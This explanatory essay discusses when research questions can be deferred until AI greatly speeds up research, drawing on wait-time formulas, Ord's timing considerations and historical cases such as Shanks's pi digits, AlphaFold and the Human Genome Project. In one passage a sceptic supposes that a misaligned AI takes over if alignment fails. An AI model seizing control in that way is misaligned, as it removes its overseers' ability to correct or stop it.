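# Which research questions can be left to later researchers with AI help

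## What does it mean to leave a question to later researchers?

Deferring a research question means putting off most work on it, expecting that later researchers will be able to answer it with far less effort using artificial intelligence (AI). Writers on the subject often call this "punting". The idea relies on the forecast that AI systems will soon do a large share of research, and on the fact that working on one question leaves researchers less time for others.

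Drug discovery is the clearest case. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suppose that AI soon transforms the search for new medicines. A chemist who looks for drug candidates by hand today would then make a difference only to the years before the AI methods arrive. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory finds one promising compound a year, and four years from now AI tools begin to find a hundred a year. The tools would match the laboratory's four years of work in about two weeks. This example covers only the search for candidates. The same paper lists drug development among the areas that AI would speed up less, because the experiments are slow or expensive. A single project may therefore include one step that can wait and another that should start early.

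MacAskill and Moorhouse offer the example of drug candidates as a concession to a sceptic who would defer nearly everything except alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. The sceptic would leave the rest to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The sceptic reasons that if alignment fails, the AI takes over and no other preparation will have mattered, and if it succeeds, the superintelligence can deal with the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for drug candidates but reject it as a general rule.

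### The argument in premises

*Which questions can't we punt?* (Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar, 2026) gives the fullest case for deferring research questions. Lizka Vaintrob, of the research organisation Forethought, posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum on 23 February 2026. It is about AI strategy, the study of how AI may develop and what people should do about it, but the reasoning also applies to other fields. The essay uses "AI uplift" to mean the factor by which AI help increases the research done on a question in a given time.

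1. There are more open questions than researchers have the capacity or the time to answer.
2. At some point AI uplift will multiply that capacity many times over.
3. The later work will then swamp whatever anyone adds to a question today, unless people use today's work before that point, or it brings the uplift forward or improves it.
4. Present effort should therefore go first to questions whose answers people need before the uplift arrives, and to the uplift itself.

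Deferring a question is worthwhile because researchers are scarce, and the person who would have answered it can work on something that cannot wait. If there were researchers to spare, nobody would lose much by answering the question early, even if later work superseded the answer.

MacAskill and Moorhouse support the claim about capacity with estimates of growth in research effort. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. In March 2025, they estimated that the amount of AI work a given stock of computing power can do grows about tenfold a year, and that the computing power available to run AI systems multiplies by about 2.5 a year. Together, these trends would increase the number of AI workers at a given level of ability 25-fold each year. If both trends hold until AI research effort equals the human total, and continue afterwards, AI effort would reach a hundred times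 the human level about a year and a half later. That is a long extrapolation, and it concerns research as a whole, so a particular field could get its share much later. Vaintrob and her co-authors also expect some of the new capacity to come from people, as more of them turn their attention to AI.

Their argument also assumes that AI progress is fairly continuous, so that small transformations tend to come before the corresponding big ones. They state this assumption openly but leave it out of their short summary of the case. Without it, AI might not become good enough to help with the deferred questions before the events those questions concern. Someone who expects a leap from today's systems to superintelligence has much less reason to defer questions that bear on superintelligence.

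For issues that belong to a late stage of AI development, Vaintrob and colleagues would assume by default that a question can wait, and take it up only if they found an active reason to call it timely. A question is timely if people need its answer, or must begin work on it, before AI can help substantially with it. It would no longer be enough for an area to be important and have few people working on it. They want this approach to guide much of the field's effort, but they leave room for people who follow their curiosity or who think first about what ultimately matters most. They add that even during very rapid AI progress, waiting a little longer will bring more and better labour, so later researchers will also have reason to defer some questions.

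The three authors call the time before AI help arrives the "early period." For concreteness, they define it as ending a month or two after research capacity on AI strategy reaches 100 times today's level. The extra month or two gives the new capacity time to produce something. Their "eyeballed guess" is that the period will last five years, with a range of perhaps 1.5 to 15. Counted from the date of the essay, it would end in early 2031, but possibly as soon as the second half of 2027 or as late as 2041. A question that needs an answer in 2033 can therefore be left to later researchers if the central guess is right, but not if the period lasts until 2041.

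The definition also measures the early period by strategic research alone, which has an odd consequence they acknowledge: what happens in the period depends on the order in which AI acquires its abilities. If AI becomes good at strategic research only after it has changed the economy or the balance of military power, those upheavals fall within the early period, and people must face them largely with their own understanding. If strategic research comes early, the period may be fairly quiet.

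### Bostrom's "philosophy with a deadline"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this idea before today's AI systems made it pressing, in the last chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline". He described a discovery as moving the arrival of information from a later time to an earlier one. The discoverer therefore contributes the value of having the answer sooner, which can be far less than the value of the answer itself. Having it sooner is worth a lot if people use the result at once. If the only use is to support further theory, having it sooner is worth a lot only when that theory is itself important and urgent.

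Bostrom suggested that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, might in some cases mean that the winner has spent a life on the wrong problem. He proposed postponing some of the eternal questions of mathematics and philosophy and leaving them to "our hopefully more competent successors", while able people work on making such successors more likely. In *Superintelligence 29*, the host of an online reading group on Bostrom's book summarised the advice as working on time-sensitive problems instead of timeless ones.

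Häggström, a mathematician, quoted Bostrom's passage at length in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014) and largely agreed with it, though he expected it to anger his colleagues. But he found a puzzle in it. Two groups had announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day. Suppose that they worked independently, that the second proof adds nothing to the first, and that the proof would have taken another ten years if neither group had worked on it. Then neither group made the result available any sooner, because the other group had it too. Bostrom's measure gives each paper no value, although together the two papers brought the result forward by ten years. The measure is sound for one person deciding what to do next, but the value of a whole field's work is not the sum of the values it assigns to each person's work. The argument in premises has the same limit. It concerns the value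 of a little more work on a question, so it cannot show that everyone should stop.

A commenter under the post raised a more practical difficulty. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result in matrix algebra about a century old, became part of the basis of Google's search engine. The commenter wrote that a delay of fifty years in finding the theorem would have made no difference but two hundred would have mattered, and asked who could have known that beforehand. Häggström replied that researchers set priorities under uncertainty anyway and have to do it as well as they can. The commenter's own figures also weaken the objection to waiting for AI, since a delay of five or even fifteen years is much shorter than the fifty that would have made no difference here. The commenter also made a point that is harder to set aside, that the real discovery often lay in posing a fruitful question, so an AI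 that only solved problems people had already formulated would leave much of mathematics undone.

Häggström also asked whether mathematics might be valuable because people do it, in which case leaving it to AI would destroy that value. He thought this view arbitrary and a poor argument to give taxpayers, although he admitted that he enjoys chess games between computers much less than games between grandmasters. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that mathematicians strive to understand structures and that proven theorems are a by-product. People who hold that view have a reason to keep doing mathematics whatever the forecasts about AI, but hardly a reason to want a particular answer by a particular date.

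In 2014, Bostrom wanted to postpone work on pure mathematics and metaphysics to free people to work on the problem of superintelligence. In 2026, Vaintrob and her co-authors applied the same reasoning to research on superintelligence itself, and proposed postponing much of that too.

### What deferring is not

Deferring a question differs from abandoning it because someone who defers it is still counting on an answer, and so has to keep checking whether the AI help is coming. Bostrom explained in a footnote that he meant some of the best minds, at the margin, might want to turn to problems where a slightly earlier answer makes a difference, not that everyone should give up pure mathematics or philosophy. Vaintrob and her co-authors are willing to postpone even questions that in the end seem more important than the ones they would work on now. They would still often spend a small effort on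 a rough first answer, partly in case they have misjudged what can wait.

Deferring a question also differs from delegating it to AI today. A researcher who delegates it wants an answer now and accepts the quality that current systems can reach, while one who defers it goes without a proper answer for now, betting that AI systems will become better or far more numerous.

Waiting for evidence is easy to confuse with deferring a question to later researchers, since both mean putting the question aside and expecting to do better later. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a hundred times as many competent researchers could answer the question today. If they could, the missing ingredient is labour, which AI can supply. If they could not, because the facts do not exist yet, AI may help little until the facts appear. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave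 a reason of the second kind for not working on the danger of AI "turning evil". In an interview quoted in *Superintelligence 29*, he compared it to overpopulation on Mars, a problem so distant that he did not know how to work on it productively. He was waiting for the problem to take shape, and would presumably have said the same with a far larger staff.

The two reasons often apply together. Vaintrob and her co-authors would postpone designing legal systems for living alongside superintelligent AI, both because AI will help with the work and because the relevant information will be easier to get. It is still useful to distinguish the reasons, because AI could become able to do the work years before the information is available.

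### Who the later researchers are

"Later researchers" can mean people who use AI tools as scientists now use statistical software, mixed teams in which AI systems do most of the work and people direct or review it, or AI systems working alone. Vaintrob and her co-authors mostly write as if people will still ask the questions and will have plenty of AI labour and advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse's sceptic leaves the problems to a superintelligence. Bostrom allowed for either people or a superintelligence, since he thought that even moderately enhanced human minds would outdo today's thinkers on fundamental questions.

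The choice among these arrangements determines who judges the answer. If people judge it, how much they must rely on its source depends largely on the task. A crisp task, such as checking a proof, has clear criteria of success on which experts agree. Readers can test the answer themselves, so it hardly matters who or what produced it. A fuzzy task, such as judging whether a proposed constitution would serve a country for a century, has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether anyone has done it well. Readers then have to rely to some degree on the source. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI systems could build a track record on questions whose answers people can later verify, such as those in mathematics, and that the resulting trust might extend to more contested subjects, though a good record in mathematics is weak evidence of good judgement about constitutions.

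Even if AI will make research far easier, there are two main reasons to work on a question now. First, people may need the answer before AI can help, for instance because a treaty that will bind them for decades is already under negotiation. Second, the help may arrive in time but still be something nobody should rely on for that question. Vaintrob and her co-authors mention the risk that early systems will bury researchers in "convincing-seeming slop". Either reason can apply without the other. A proof that people need next year cannot wait, even though it is easy to check, while a question in ethics may have no deadline, but people might never know whether to believe an AI's answer to it.

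## When does waiting for better tools pay?

Someone who plans to put off a piece of work until the tools improve has to decide how long to wait. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) derives an exact formula for the best waiting time for one simple kind of work, a long computation on a machine that cannot be replaced partway through.

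### A job for a computer

Gottbrath and his co-authors used the version of Moore's law in which the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months. A scientist with a fixed budget can buy a machine and start now, or wait and buy a faster one. Suppose the job would take N months on today's machine, and the speed of new machines doubles every d months.

1. After a wait of s months, the best machine on sale is 2^(s/d) times as fast as today's.
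2. On that machine the job takes N·2^(−s/d) months.
3. Counted from today, the job finishes at month s + N·2^(−s/d).
4. Waiting longer increases the first term and shrinks the second. The finish comes earliest where the derivative with respect to s is zero, so that 1 − N·(ln 2/d)·2^(−s/d) = 0.
5. Write t_c for d/ln 2. Solving for s gives the best wait, t_c·ln(N/t_c).

The quantity t_c is the time it takes for computer speed to grow by a factor of e, about 2.72. If speed doubles every 18 months, t_c is about 26 months. If a job would take less than t_c on today's machine, the logarithm is negative and the scientist should start at once. If it would take longer, the scientist should wait to start until the machines on sale can do it in t_c.

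The group gave the example of a job that would take 41.2 months on a machine bought today. The best time to begin it is a year from now, on a machine about 1.6 times as fast, which would finish in another 26 months, 3.25 months sooner than the machine bought today. The saving is small because the job is not much longer than t_c. (For a 40-month job, the group read a saving of five months off their graph, but their formula gives less than three.) Waiting saves far more time on a very long job. One that would take 260 months if started today would be done in about 86 months if the scientist waited 60 months before starting.

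The chemist Daan Frenkel reached the same threshold, 2.17 years, in *Simulations* (2012), a paper on the pitfalls of computer simulation. He imagined a race between a group that starts immediately and a rival that waits for a faster computer, and concluded that nobody should buy a computer for a calculation that will take several years. He admitted that assuming the first group never upgrades is somewhat unrealistic, and warned that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

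### Starships

A starship's crew cannot upgrade the technology it left with (Kennedy, 2013). In an earlier paper, *Interstellar Travel*, Kennedy (2006) calculated when such a crew should leave for Barnard's Star, six light years away. According to Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight, he started with a ship travelling at 150 kilometres a second, which would need 12,000 years to get there. He found that if growth continues at about 1.4% a year, the best time to leave is about 635 years from now, and the journey will then take 145 years (quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap*).

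These figures fit the Arizona formula if speed doubles every century, which makes t_c about 144 years. Growth of 1.4% a year would double speed in only 50 years, but the numbers agree if the 1.4% refers to the power available to the ship, since speed rises with the square root of energy. Kennedy also considered a crew that waits 690 years for a ship that can make the trip in 100. It would arrive in year 790, about ten years after a crew that left 55 years earlier. So even a large error in timing does little harm near the best departure date.

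Kennedy worried about what he called an incentive trap. Voyagers who expect a faster ship to overtake them have a reason to stay home, and as long as growth continues, they will always expect a faster ship. He argued that there is a best date to leave, and that a crew leaving then will arrive before anyone who leaves earlier or later. He therefore thought it irrational to keep waiting for fear of being overtaken, especially since growth might slow, which could make an earlier departure better.

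The advice changes with the growth rate. In *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, Heller (2017) found that the top speeds of vehicles, from a steam locomotive of 1804 to the Voyager 1 probe, doubled about every 15 years, growing 4.72% a year. At that rate, t_c falls to 21.6 years. A trip that would take a century with today's craft would arrive soonest, about 55 years from now, by leaving in 33 years. Waiting no longer helps once the trip would take about 20 years. For Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, this means launching as soon as a probe can reach roughly a fifth of the speed of light.

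Heller cautioned that small changes in the growth rate greatly change such predictions. His record of speeds also contains jumps. The Starshot project aims to use lasers to push tiny sails to a fifth of the speed of light. If it flew around 2040, it would by his estimate reach that speed about 150 years earlier than steady growth would predict.

### Research whose tools improve along the way

Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School applied the wait calculation to AI while GPT-4 was still the strongest model. In *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, an essay for his newsletter One Useful Thing, he advised anyone planning a novel, a piece of software or an academic paper to estimate how long the project would take, how far AI would advance in that time, and whether waiting would save more time than it took.

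If a research project would take 24 months with today's tools, and improving tools double the speed of research every 4 months, then t_c is 5.8 months. A team that had to keep the tools it started with would finish soonest by waiting about 8.2 months. It would then finish at about month 14, ten months sooner than if it had started at once.

A reader of Mollick's essay pointed out why this is the wrong model for most projects. Travellers in space cannot fit an engine invented after they left, but a project already under way can switch to a new AI model on the day of its release, and it brings along its data, its tests and its understanding of the problem. The speed of such a project rises as it goes. If the team starts at month a, the work it has done by month T, measured in months of work at today's speed, is t_c·(2^(T/d) − 2^(a/d)). Setting this equal to N gives the finish:

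T = t_c·ln(2^(a/d) + N/t_c)

Each month of waiting now makes the project finish later, no matter how long the project is or how fast the tools improve. The table compares four starting dates for the 24-month project.

| Start (month) | Finish if the team keeps its starting tools | Finish if the team upgrades as it goes | Months of work if it upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 10.5 | 6.5 |
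| 8.2 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 15.0 | 14.4 | 2.4 |

Starting early never delays the answer, but it saves little time for the labour involved. A team that starts at once has done about three quarters of the work by month 8.2 and needs another 1.2 months, while a team that starts in month 8.2 needs 4 months. The first team finishes about 2.8 months earlier but works about 5.5 months more in total.

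The case for waiting therefore depends on what else the team could do with the months of work it saves. At the outset, waiting a month delays the answer by about six days and saves about 0.8 months of work. As the tools improve, each further month of waiting delays the answer more and saves less work. By month 8.2, it delays the answer by about half a month and saves about half a month of work. A team that values having the answer a month sooner as much as a month of its own labour should start at that point, which is also the best date in the original calculation. If having the answer a month sooner is worth more than N/t_c months of labour, here about 4.2, the team should start today.

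The team also needs a better use for the labour it saves. If it moves to a second question that is equally important and that AI will speed up just as much, it gains nothing, because it has only changed which answer comes first. Deferring the first question is worthwhile when the other work cannot wait, or when AI will help less with it.

The 4-month doubling time is an assumption chosen to make the effect visible, not a measured speed of research. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, noted that even in AI research it is difficult to compare the size of AI's contributions with human effort, and that people mostly report the successes. Waiting helps much less if the doubling time is longer. At 12 months, the same project with fixed tools is best begun after 5.7 months, and it finishes only one month sooner than if it had started at once. Above about 16.6 months, there is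 no reason to wait. If the team can upgrade its tools during the project and the doubling time is 12 months, starting on the best date for fixed tools instead of today delays the finish by 2.6 months and saves 3.1 months of work. With a 4-month doubling time, the same comparison gave a saving of 5.5 months of work for nearly the same delay.

### What a project cannot change midway

Real projects fall between the two models, because a team can replace some of its tools midway but not others. Training large AI models is a well-studied case. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) asked when a developer with a fixed deadline should buy its hardware and begin. If the price-performance of hardware grows at a rate g, the best run lasts 1/g, which is the same as t_c. At the growth rate they estimated, that is about 3.6 years.

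They then let the developer's budget grow as well. If the developer had to buy all its hardware at the start, the best run length fell to about nine months, because starting later meant having more money to spend. If it could add hardware during the run, the best length went back to 3.6 years, because it could use the extra money without delaying the start. In an analysis they added in May 2026, the developer could add hardware but had to keep the training method it began with. Because methods were also improving quickly, the best length was only about ten months.

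For research in general, this suggests waiting only for improvements that a project could not adopt after it starts. A historian reading through an archive can easily change software every month. A team that surveys the same families every year for a decade has to keep its questions mostly the same so that the answers are comparable. The historian therefore has little reason to wait for better software, but the team has reason to delay its first survey if AI is likely to help design a better questionnaire within a few months.

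Developers may not plan this way much in practice. A student in a mentoring programme checked *The longest training run* against a dataset of 95 runs. The resulting post, *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, reports that the average run used chips about two and a half years out of date, and that longer runs showed no sign of having been delayed to wait for better hardware. Researchers in the open-source group EleutherAI told the student that progress comes in jumps too unpredictable to plan around. None of the runs lasted more than six months, so the data hardly tested the longer limits. Epoch AI, the institute that published the original model, has since put the limit at roughly nine months and still regards it as sound. Both positions can be right, since runs beyond the limit can waste money even if nobody uses the limit to choose a starting date.

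### Ord on the timing of labour

The wait calculation assumes that all work on a project is interchangeable and that only the tools change. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord instead asked when to do different kinds of work that might prevent human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. He found one consideration that favours working later and four that favour working sooner.

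*Nearsightedness* favours delay, because the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Ord imagined someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer, then learns that AI was not the most pressing risk, that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. She could have achieved more by working later, when she knew more.

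*Course setting* means finding out whether an effort is heading in the right direction and changing it if not. It is best done early, because every year on the wrong course adds to the loss. *Self-improvement* is also best done early, since a person who learns a skill at 25 has more years to use it than one who learns it at 45. Ord limited this to improvements that last and need little upkeep. He used *growth* to mean using labour now to have more of it later, for instance by raising money or recruiting people. He thought an early hour of movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

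The last consideration is *serial depth*, the number of research stages that must be done one after another. Research with many such stages has to begin early enough to complete them all, however many people are available at the end. Ord was least sure of this consideration, and the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. This was partly because later researchers would have better tools, and partly because early researchers might work on the wrong risk, go about it in the wrong way, or do what others would have done anyway. He thought it equally plausible that labour spent on growth or on a better direction was worth ten times as much early as late. Neither figure comes from a model, and Ord suggested that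 quantitative work might turn up effects he had missed.

Ord's conclusions also depended on how much time was left. Surveys of AI researchers then gave 2040 or 2050 as the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI, which left 25 to 35 years. Vaintrob and her co-authors now guess that large AI help with strategic research is about five years away. A movement that takes ten years to grow would come too late to do the work of those five years. A two-year chain of research would take up almost half of that period, compared with less than a tenth of Ord's. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem, at least for AI, because researchers can now study systems they could only imagine in 2014. These changes make direct work on timely questions look better than it did to Ord, but they do little for questions about a distant future, which is still as hard to foresee.

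Ord allowed for some direct research even in the early years, to find out whether a risk was credible or to win the academic standing that would attract others to the field. One reader argued for more, because a movement that only talks about doing research attracts people who like to talk about research, and because concrete work teaches things that planning can't. In January 2026 a moderator drew Effective Altruism Forum readers back to the essay with a poll on whether the past decade should have seen more investment in community growth at the expense of research. One commenter leaned towards yes because the community was still short of the talent and power that big problems demand, but he hesitated to criticize what had been a marked success. These few comments are not enough evidence to judge whether the advice was right.

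### Waiting as a habit

Mollick had reason to regret not waiting. While he was planning a better version of a game that helped teams come up with ideas, GPT-4 became better than most people at that task. Even so, he would not let a calculation about whether to wait stop him from doing anything he wanted to do, and he warned that waiting can become a habit.

One danger of waiting is what he called a learning trap. He could get AI to help him build teaching games only because he had spent years building them by hand. The formula for projects that upgrade counts early labour only as work done, not as practice. Suppose that the team that starts at month 8.2 works at half speed throughout because it lacks experience. It then finishes at about month 14.6, and starting early saves 5.1 months instead of 2.8. If a team can gain the skill a question requires only by working on that question, waiting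 may lose it much of the benefit of better tools.

He also warned of a broader incentive trap than Kennedy's. A person can put off everything in the hope that an AI will do it some day, and miss the pleasure of doing it. The sceptics about AI progress may also be right, in which case the help will come late or never.

A properly done wait calculation offers some protection against endless delay because it sets a date to stop waiting. For a job with fixed tools, the wait ends as soon as the current tools could finish the work in t_c months, even though better ones are still on the way. Someone who asks only whether next year's tools will be better will never begin, because the answer will be yes every year.

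Waiting for better tools doesn't help if everyone waits. A reader of Centauri Dreams recalled a computation that took a $100,000 machine a year in 1982, and that his $400 home computer could later repeat in under two hours. He wrote that he could have saved himself the year, but only because he was not the one building the hardware. If every buyer had waited for a faster model, the sales that paid for faster models would have collapsed. The calculation of when to start takes the doubling time as given, which is reasonable for a historian or a chemist whose choices don't affect the pace of AI. Researchers whose own work makes AI more useful for research cannot take it as given, because if they wait, the help that everyone else is counting on will arrive later.

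## What happened when better tools overtook earlier effort?

Researchers have often finished a long piece of work and then seen a new tool do the same job in a fraction of the time. Some of the earlier work turned out to be useless, some was used to build the new tool, and some had already served its purpose by the time the tool arrived.

### Work that came to nothing

William Shanks, who ran a boarding school in the north-east of England, began computing pi by hand in 1850. Brian Hayes tells the story in *Pencil, Paper, and Pi* (American Scientist, 2014). Shanks had 530 decimal places by January 1853, 607 that spring and 707 in 1873. In the spring of 1853 he probably dropped a zero while copying out a repeating decimal, and he made at least three more mistakes soon afterwards. His value of pi is wrong from the 528th place on, including the hundred places he added in 1873, because he built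 them on the earlier figures.

The mistakes Shanks made in calculating pi in 1853 went unnoticed for about ninety years. According to MacTutor's *William Shanks*, D. F. Ferguson recalculated pi in 1944 and found that his value differed from Shanks's. By January 1947, Ferguson had reached 710 decimal places with a desk calculator. MacTutor's *A chronology of π* lists 2,037 places for the early electronic computer ENIAC in 1949 and more than 100,000 for an IBM machine in 1961.

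Waiting would have saved Shanks all of this labour, and other people would have lost almost nothing, since anyone relying on the later digits would probably have found the errors sooner. But Shanks died in 1882, so for him waiting would have meant leaving the calculation to somebody else. He also expected little from the result. He wrote that he wanted to fill "scanty intervals of leisure" with something original, and as a pastime the work was not wasted.

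The formula he used has lasted much better than his digits. The simplest series for pi needs about 10^n terms to give n correct digits, so 700 digits would take around 10^700 terms, more than any computer could ever add up. Shanks used a formula that John Machin had found in 1706:

π = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239)

Machin's formula saved more arithmetic than any machine could. It needed only 506 terms for the first arctangent and fewer for the second, and John Wrench was still using it for a new computation in 1946.

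Better tools have also overtaken earlier work in AI research. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that researchers tend to plan as if the computing power available to them will stay the same, and improve their programs by building in what people know about the task. When computation becomes much cheaper, more general methods that use a lot of it do better.

Sutton's examples cover several decades. Many researchers in computer chess had tried to program a human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when a machine relying on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Computer Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later. In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition in which methods based on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation.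 In computer vision, researchers designed programs to look for edges and other features they thought important, until neural networks that learned their own features performed much better. Sutton called the attempt to make programs work the way researchers thought their own minds worked a "colossal waste" of researchers' time. He thought it could also hold a field back, because researchers grow attached to their approach and their programs become too complicated to benefit from more computing power.

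Sutton also wrote that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. How much effort was wasted therefore depends on how much use people got from the programs before better ones replaced them, and he did not discuss that use. He also did not recommend waiting. The statistical methods were ready for the speech competition because people had developed them while computers were still slow, instead of waiting for faster ones.

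A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that the human effort had moved elsewhere. People had designed image-labelling networks to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture, and they had put their own knowledge into the training data by labelling it. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to say that AI had succeeded without this effort. His objection that Moore's law was slowing down has held up less well, since MacAskill and Moorhouse found six years later that the computing power available for AI was still growing rapidly.

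Brooks's point about labels limits what one can conclude from Sutton's examples. Hand-designed features are mostly gone, but the systems that replaced them learned from training data people had prepared.

### Work that the better tool needed

The clearest case of a later tool drawing on earlier work comes from biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment is slow and expensive. According to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, scientists since the mid-1950s have determined more than 180,000 structures of proteins and related molecules and collected them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)* reports that at least 60,000 structural biologists contribute to it. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB* cites an estimate that repeating the work would cost about $19 billion, or roughly $100,000 a structure.

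AlphaFold2, an AI system from DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. The public database of its predictions opened in 2021 with about 300,000 structures and later grew to more than 214 million, as *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* reports. That is over a thousand predictions for every structure in the archive of experimentally determined structures.

AlphaFold2 could not have been built in the form it took if structural biologists had all waited for it, although those numbers alone suggest that they should have. It learned to predict structures from the archive, which by then held more than 170,000 of them, according to *Structural biology*. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB* states that the recent advances in prediction "would not have been possible" without these examples. That article describes the archive's own services, so it might be expected to stress the archive's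 worth, but *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era*, a review of the field, also credits the growth of the archive with making such methods possible.

The same reasoning doesn't justify every structure in the archive. Suppose a laboratory spent 2019 on a protein of no special interest. It had the structure perhaps two years before AlphaFold could have predicted it, and it added one example to about 170,000. AlphaFold would have worked just as well without that example. Yet the whole effort was worth far more than the sum of each laboratory's marginal contribution, as in Häggström's puzzle about the two proofs. A laboratory that saw AlphaFold coming could reasonably have skipped its routine proteins, provided most other laboratories didn't do the same.

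AlphaFold has not ended experiments either. Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool (2024), in *AlphaFold two years on*, describe structural biologists using its predictions to determine structures faster. Researchers also still compare the predictions with large numbers of experimental structures to learn where they can trust the system. All three work at Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaFold, so they had little reason to exaggerate the need for such checks.

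The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, seems at first to be a much stronger case for waiting. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) estimates that producing the first human genome sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion. The often-quoted $3 billion also covered research on other organisms, new technology and work on ethics. According to the Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget*, human sequencing was only a small fraction of that total.

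A rough draft of the human genome, finished in June 2000, took 15 months and cost about $300 million. In 2006 a draft cost about $14 million, and by late 2015 it cost less than $1,500. In February 2026 Element Biosciences announced a machine that it said could read a whole genome for $100, according to a newspaper report quoted in Human Progress' *San Diego Startup Goes Toe-to-Toe with Gene-Sequencing Giant Illumina* (2026).

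Judging by these prices, waiting six years would have saved about 95% of the cost of the draft, but the later genomes were cheap partly because the first one existed. The machines that brought the price down after 2007 read DNA in short fragments, and a computer then has to put the fragments in order. NHGRI's prices since January 2008 are for projects that already have a reference genome to guide this step. Without one, a laboratory would have to read the same DNA more times to get a usable result.

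The project also made sequencing cheaper. As it was ending in 2003, NHGRI estimated that a second reference genome would cost about $50 million with the methods then in use, at most a tenth of what the first had cost. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project* credits a deliberate effort to improve the technology with helping the project finish two years early, but the institute paid for much of the work, so it is not a neutral judge. Others might have developed cheaper methods anyway, though perhaps later, since the project gave developers a large and certain customer. The 95% saving assumes that prices would have fallen just as fast if nobody had been sequencing a human genome.

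Part of the human genome was left to later researchers. By 2003 the Human Genome Project had covered 92% of the genome, with fewer than 400 gaps. That was about as far as the technology allowed, because the project's methods could not read some complex or highly repetitive stretches. Another consortium filled in the remaining gaps in 2022. During those 19 years biologists could use most of the genome, and nobody had to spend heavily on sequencing the hardest part with the old methods.

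### Work that paid off before the tool arrived

In January 1998, Travis Metcalfe was a doctoral student at the University of Texas, studying the interiors of white dwarfs, the hot, dense remnants of ordinary stars. Some white dwarfs pulsate, and the rhythm depends on their internal structure. He computed model stars with different masses, temperatures and compositions until one pulsated like the real star. To search for a match, he used a genetic algorithm, which tries many combinations of values, keeps and recombines the better ones, and repeats this over hundreds of generations (Metcalfe, 2001, *Computational Asteroseismology*).

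A single fit required calculating hundreds of thousands of model stars, which would have kept one computer busy for more than two months. Metcalfe and his colleagues therefore linked 64 stripped-down PCs at a cost of about $25,000. The linked PCs ran about 60 times as fast as one, so two months of computing took about a day. Metcalfe reported that by August 2001, a machine with 16 newer processors could match theirs in less space and for less money.

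He did not regret building it. The thesis cites the 26-month limit that Gottbrath and his co-authors had derived, and his own computations took less time than that. By 2001 he had estimated that oxygen makes up 84% of the core of one white dwarf, and used this to estimate the rate of a nuclear reaction that matters for understanding supernovae. If he had waited three years for the better machine, he would have saved some money and a good deal of time replacing cheap power supplies, but he would only have been starting his computations then.

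He would have planned the purchase differently, though, with better parts, fewer machines and more room for upgrades. The machine he built could not easily be upgraded to faster processors. For a few hundred dollars more, he could have bought circuit boards that accepted them, and by 2001 he could have nearly tripled the machine's speed for the price of the processors alone.

The search method stayed in use longer than the machine. In *A Stellar Model-fitting Pipeline for Asteroseismic Data from the Kepler Mission*, Metcalfe, Creevey and Christensen-Dalsgaard (2009) made a parallel genetic algorithm the "cornerstone" of their software for analysing data from NASA's Kepler space telescope. *Properties of 42 Solar-type Kepler Targets from the Asteroseismic Modeling Portal* (2014) applied the algorithm to 42 stars, this time on supercomputers. The software was still being developed in 2023,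 when Metcalfe, Townsend and Ball replaced the program that computes the model stars in *Overview and Validation of the Asteroseismic Modeling Portal v2.0*.

Metcalfe would have lost a thesis by waiting three years, but waiting in protein research could have led to deaths. After the virus that causes COVID-19 appeared, scientists determined the structures of its proteins by experiment. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* says this work helped them understand how the virus operates, identify possible treatments and develop vaccines. It doesn't estimate how much longer the vaccines would have taken without the structures, but the need was urgent in 2020, and the database of AlphaFold predictions opened only in 2021.

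Scientists could determine those structures because their field had spent decades improving its experimental methods. If structural biologists had stopped work in 2000, confident that a computer would one day predict protein shapes, they would have faced the pandemic without the prediction system and with twenty years less experimental practice. Nobody in 2000 could have known that people would need the answers in 2020. Calculations of how long to wait are based on how fast tools improve and don't account for deadlines that nobody can foresee.

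### How far the cases can be trusted

These cases cannot show how often waiting is worthwhile, because all of them are well known for something striking. Shanks is remembered because machines later made his labour look absurd, but a scientist who put a question aside for a tool that never came would have left much less of a record. The collection also benefits from hindsight, since structural biologists in the 1970s could not have known that their work would supply examples for a neural network.

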